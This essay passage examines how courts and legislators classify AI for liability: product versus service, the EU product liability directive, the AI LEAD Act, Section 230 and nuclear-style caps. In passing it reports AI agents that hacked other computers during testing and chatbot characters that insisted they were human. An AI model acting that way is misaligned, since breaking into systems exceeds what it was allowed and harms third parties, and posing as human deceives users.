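A judge in one of these cases could ask a language model for the best arguments that ChatGPT is a product and that it is a service. Both would probably be good. The model would cite *Brookes* and the federal social media ruling for the first, and *Winter*, *Rodgers* and *Meow Media* for the second. The judge would learn which precedents to read and where the two sides disagree, which is useful and would take a law clerk much longer to work out.

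The judge would not learn from the briefs which side is right, because the model would write just as smoothly for the side that ought to lose. Good briefs on both sides aren't a sign that the question is close either, since most models in the abstention tests also argued from irrelevant precedents.

A judge can easily check for some errors in such briefs by looking up whether anybody adopted the *Grindr* recommendation, whether *Lemmon* decided anything about strict liability, and whether Conway held that chatbot output is not speech. The choice of factors is harder to check, because a brief can describe real cases accurately and still leave out the one factor that hurts its side. For example, a brief for OpenAI that never mentions the missing safeguards puts the case in the first row of the table, and a brief for the Raines that never mentions what ChatGPT wrote puts it in the third.

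It is better to ask the model to code the facts for both sides, identify the factor that decides the outcome, and give the reason for including it. The judge can then compare that reason with the purpose of strict liability. Courts adopted it partly because manufacturers can prevent defects or spread their cost more easily than the people who get hurt, and because buyers cannot inspect what they buy. Sewell's parents could not see how the characters worked, just as Mrs Donoghue could not see into the bottle. On the other side, the court in *Winter* feared that strict liability would lead publishers to stop printing useful ideas, and it is unclear whether it would lead companies to stop their chatbots from discussing Stoicism, medicine or grief with anyone.

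The model can set out those reasons, but deciding how much each should count means choosing who should bear the losses from such deaths, and someone accountable for the decision has to make that choice. In the San Francisco cases, a judge who asked ChatGPT would also be consulting a system that the defendant trained.

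## What lawmakers compare AI to: products, publishers and nuclear plants

A judge deciding whether ChatGPT is a product must work from earlier cases and their reasoning, but a legislature can settle the matter by passing a statute. Earlier decisions don't bind lawmakers, so a comparison only gives them a reason to borrow an existing rule for something else. They can borrow part of the rule, alter it, or drop the comparison when it becomes awkward. A constitution still limits them. For example, if a chatbot's words are protected speech, Congress cannot remove that protection by calling the chatbot a product.

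This freedom makes a false analogy easier to enact and harder to remove. In court, the opposing lawyer can attack a bad comparison and a higher court can reject it, but a statute based on one usually stays in force until the legislature changes it. A lawmaker's analogy can be checked the same way as a precedent, by finding out why the original rule exists and whether that reason applies to AI.

### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

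Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy* (2023) lists 55 analogies for AI, including black boxes, animals, judges, weapons and pollutants. A lawmaker who thinks of AI as a pollutant will probably look for something like emission limits, while one who thinks of it as a judge will ask about bias and appeals.

Maas argues that such comparisons influence technology at five stages: invention, academic study, agenda-setting, legislation and court rulings. The evidence is mainly past disputes over the internet and AI in which the choice of analogy affected the rule. These disputes are reasonable evidence that comparisons matter, but it is hard to tell from them whether a comparison changed lawmakers' minds or whether lawmakers chose it to defend a view they already held.

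Experiments on whether metaphors change people's policy views have had conflicting results. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) found that people were more likely to want tougher policing after reading about crime as a "beast" than as a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no such effect in follow-up experiments. Neither team tested legislators, who also hear the opposing comparison.

### Software as a product in Europe

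The European Union has gone furthest in treating AI as a product. Its 1985 rules let people claim compensation for defective products without proving carelessness. They aim for a fair balance between consumers and producers, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces those rules and defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but one that is substantially modified, including through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new product.

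A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including some misuse, especially by children. They must also consider whether it can keep learning after it is sold. Listing a dangerous product's possible side effects is not enough to make it safe.

The directive's preamble justifies liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. Much of that reasoning, and of the similar reasoning behind American strict liability, also applies to AI. The gap in knowledge between maker and user is probably larger for AI than for ordinary goods, so the directive also changes what an injured person has to prove. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and the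 court must then presume it. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The manufacturer of an ordinary product can usually state what the product should do and check each unit against that design, but an AI system may do something its developer never planned. The preamble makes a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior liable for the resulting harm. However, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defense. AI companies will probably rely on it. A claimant could answer that the defect was the system's ability to behave unexpectedly, which everybody knew about, rather than the particular behavior, which nobody foresaw. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions, as they had to choose between descriptions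 of the snail case.

The directive does not settle the chatbot cases either, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the directive would cover its software but not the information it gave. A missing age check is easier to classify as a software defect. The Florida judge in *Garcia* drew a similar line between design and ideas, and European courts may have the same trouble classifying characters that insist they are human.

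The rules also cover only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological damage, and loss of private property or data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, and the directive gives companies no claim for their own losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable under the directive for injuries to people but not for lost money. If an agent deletes another company's records, that company has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and the data are professional.

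### The exploding charger

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether this is enough. The Commission had proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrawn them in 2025. Socialist and Green members demanded new ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative: "We call it cheap, dangerous junk, and we hold the manufacturer liable". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, which regulates AI systems before anyone gets hurt.

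The charger is a good comparison for a defective product that injures a customer at home, but the directive already covers that case. Van Sparrentak also wants liability for harm during development and testing. The comparison is weaker there, because a charger in a laboratory rarely damages a stranger's property, while an AI agent under test can break into computers anywhere. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate over who answers for harm before a commercial release. If a developer runs such a test in California, it has probably neither sold the system nor put it into service in the EU, so the directive would not apply. Blasting or keeping wild animals would be a better comparison, because the law has long imposed strict liability for those activities themselves, whether or not anything is sold.

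### The AI LEAD Act and its rivals

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on September 29. Its opening findings classify AI systems as products. Sheridan Express' *Hawley Bill Would Allow Americans to Sue AI Companies for Liability* (2025) reprints Hawley's argument that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, so AI should be no different.

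| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Software, including AI, but not information or noncommercial open-source software | Nearly any software that makes or supports predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Who can sue | Injured people, or someone who takes over or brings their claim | Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General |
| Harm | Death, injury, recognized psychological damage, loss of private property or data | Death, injury, property damage, emotional distress, and financial or reputational loss |
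| What the claimant must show | The product lacked the safety that the public can expect | A careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Contract terms that limit liability | Not allowed | Not allowed if they waive rights or limit liability unreasonably |
| Status | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 | In committee, with no recorded vote |

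The bill borrows heavily from American product law. Someone who sues over a careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill applies this test to the carelessness claim but does not make clear whether a strict liability claim must also meet it. For a chatbot, the alternative design might be a version that stops a conversation about suicide, which is easier to specify than a version that never writes anything harmful.

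The definition of AI is much broader than Hawley's toy car suggests. It includes, in effect, any software that supports decisions by "algorithmic or other computational methods", so it probably covers a spam filter or a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The reason for a special statute is that AI systems take over decisions without much human oversight, and that hardly applies to either.

Financial loss counts as harm under the bill, and a "claimant" can be a company. But the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If that list is exhaustive, the company with the deleted records cannot sue for its loss. An attorney general could sue, but the damages clause covers compensation only "on behalf of individuals". This looks like a drafting mistake, since the title of the section on developers includes "harm to business or consumer".

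Supporters of the bill include the trial lawyers' association and the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill would also give trial lawyers more work. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would apply to lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, which raises concerns about fairness and due process.

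In March 2026, the legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed two more sponsors, Peter Welch and Angus King, and no recorded votes. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead a new version.

Hawley still compares AI to a product but now proposes a different liability rule. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, about AI agents that had hacked other systems, he said of the agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." The bill he was promoting would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would make a developer pay for a defect even if it had taken every possible care. Recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness,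 so calling AI a product determines very little about how strict the rule will be. Hawley introduced the hacking bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and it includes criminal penalties, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at the hearing in favor of strict liability. He also warned that hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. Other Republicans on the panel, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, emphasized competition with China, an argument about the cost of liability that would apply whatever lawmakers compared AI to.

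In October, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts that Trahan will pursue liability legislation after Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

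### AI as a publisher

Section 230, the statute that Snap relied on in *Lemmon*, came out of a dispute over comparisons. In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe, which carried newsletters it did not review, to a library or a newsstand, and dismissed a libel claim against it. In 1995 a New York state judge treated Prodigy, which screened its message boards, more like a newspaper, and held that it was the publisher of an anonymous post that accused a brokerage of fraud. A service that screened posts was therefore more exposed to libel claims than one that did not. Congress passed Section 230 the following year to remove this penalty.

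Under Section 230, an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law does not protect a service from liability for information it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. Whether it covers a chatbot therefore depends on who counts as the provider of the chatbot's words.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local plumber whom a customer has accused of overcharging in an online review. If the chatbot links to the review or quotes it accurately, the accusation comes from the customer, and the case looks much like an ordinary search result. If the chatbot answers that the plumber has a conviction for fraud, the accusation comes from the model. The Ninth Circuit gave a similar example in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008): a website that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but one that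 deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it. Summaries fall in between, and a model writing one can delete a "not" without anyone intending it.

Some reasons for the immunity do apply to language models. No company can review millions of answers before users see them, just as no forum can review every post, and the law should not punish a developer for trying to filter dangerous answers. Jess Miers, then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that generated text, like search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, derives from other people's writing and the user's request.

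The strongest reason against extending Section 230 to language models is that the law still lets victims sue whoever wrote the content, as the brokerage could. When a model invents a conviction, there is no other author, and the user who asked an honest question did nothing wrong. Immunity would therefore leave the plumber without a remedy, which was not the purpose of the 1996 rule.

The two main sponsors of Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said that it should not protect generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so a brief that cites *Gonzalez* as settling the point misrepresents the case. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an explicit exception for generative AI in 2023. Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote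 that December, and it expired with that Congress. Claims Journal reports that the present Congress has also declined to pass legislation restricting AI.

### AI as a nuclear plant

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get nuclear plants built and to make money available for accident victims. Private utilities would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no record of accidents from which to set a price. The act required operators to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

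Operators have since taken over the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The insurance covers suppliers as well as the operator, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their defenses, including the argument that they were careful. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, and in 2024 Congress extended the law to 2065.

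*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of nuclear power's liability rules for the developers of the most advanced AI. They alone would be liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, without proof of fault but up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. AI lacks accident data, as early nuclear power did. It may also benefit from a shared insurance pool, because a company that has to pay for its competitors' accidents has a reason to watch how they work.

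The case for capping AI companies' liability is much weaker. Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents because investors would not build reactors without a cap, whereas AI companies already spend enormous sums without one. Regulators can also count and license reactors, and an accident mostly affects the surrounding region, but copies of an AI model can run anywhere, and a developer that publishes its model cannot recall it. Insurers would struggle to estimate the worst case, so it would be hard to choose a limit that isn't arbitrary.

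Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes expanding liability rather than capping it. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, so Weil would let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. Developers would then have a reason to prevent the larger accident. A liability cap reduces that incentive, although compulsory insurance restores part of it.

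The product and nuclear comparisons conflict on whether liability should be capped. The preamble to the EU's product liability directive rules out financial ceilings on a manufacturer's liability because they would undermine the protection of individuals. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and those conventions let states limit what an operator pays. A lawmaker who calls AI both a product and a nuclear-scale danger still has to decide whether to limit its makers' liability.

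### Legislators who asked ChatGPT

Lawmakers have also used language models to write laws. In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word request for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. ChatGPT added ideas he had not asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter. The text seems to have worked as intended, but all 36 council members voted on it before his colleagues knew that a program had proposed part of the policy. Rosário did not reveal ChatGPT's role until the ordinance had taken effect.

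Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used ChatGPT more narrowly, to help define a deepfake in a bill on digital impersonation that became law in 2024. This was a sensible use because he disclosed it and could judge the definition himself.

Using AI for research has gone worse. Also in 2024, Alaska's education commissioner used a generative AI tool to draft a policy on phones in schools, and the draft cited academic studies that did not exist. Some of the errors were still in the document when the state board of education voted on it. Draft policies often have no equivalent of the opposing party in a court case, who has a reason to look up every citation in a filing.

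In 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an office that will use AI to help write and amend legislation, and officials expected it to make lawmaking 70% faster. Faster drafting would help little if the slow part is deciding which existing rule to borrow.

These examples show what individual lawmakers did. They are weak evidence of how often this happens or fails, because legislators don't have to disclose it and no judge reviews their sources.

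### Would a model propose the most familiar comparison?

A legislator who asks a model how to regulate AI may get whichever comparison people have written about most. This is mostly inference, and the closest evidence is Doyle and Tucker's result on common and rare state rules. Applying that result to legislation assumes that frequency in the training text also affects which comparison a model proposes, and that lawmakers then adopt that comparison. None of the cases above demonstrates either assumption. ChatGPT's additions to the water-meter ordinance show only that lawmakers may accept suggestions they did not ask for.

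There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Developers train models to give balanced answers, so a model may list ten comparisons without ranking them. A familiar comparison isn't necessarily bad either, and critics have had more time to find its faults.

If the inference is right, lawmakers would never consider some of their options. The preamble to the EU directive mentions several that get little attention in debates about AI. Some member states compensate people for harm from medicines that were not defective, and some impose special liability on those who work with genetically modified organisms. A compensation fund might suit cases like the Florida one, in which families spend years arguing over whether words can be a product defect. Lawmakers could ask a model to name such regimes and explain the reason for each before asking which one AI resembles.
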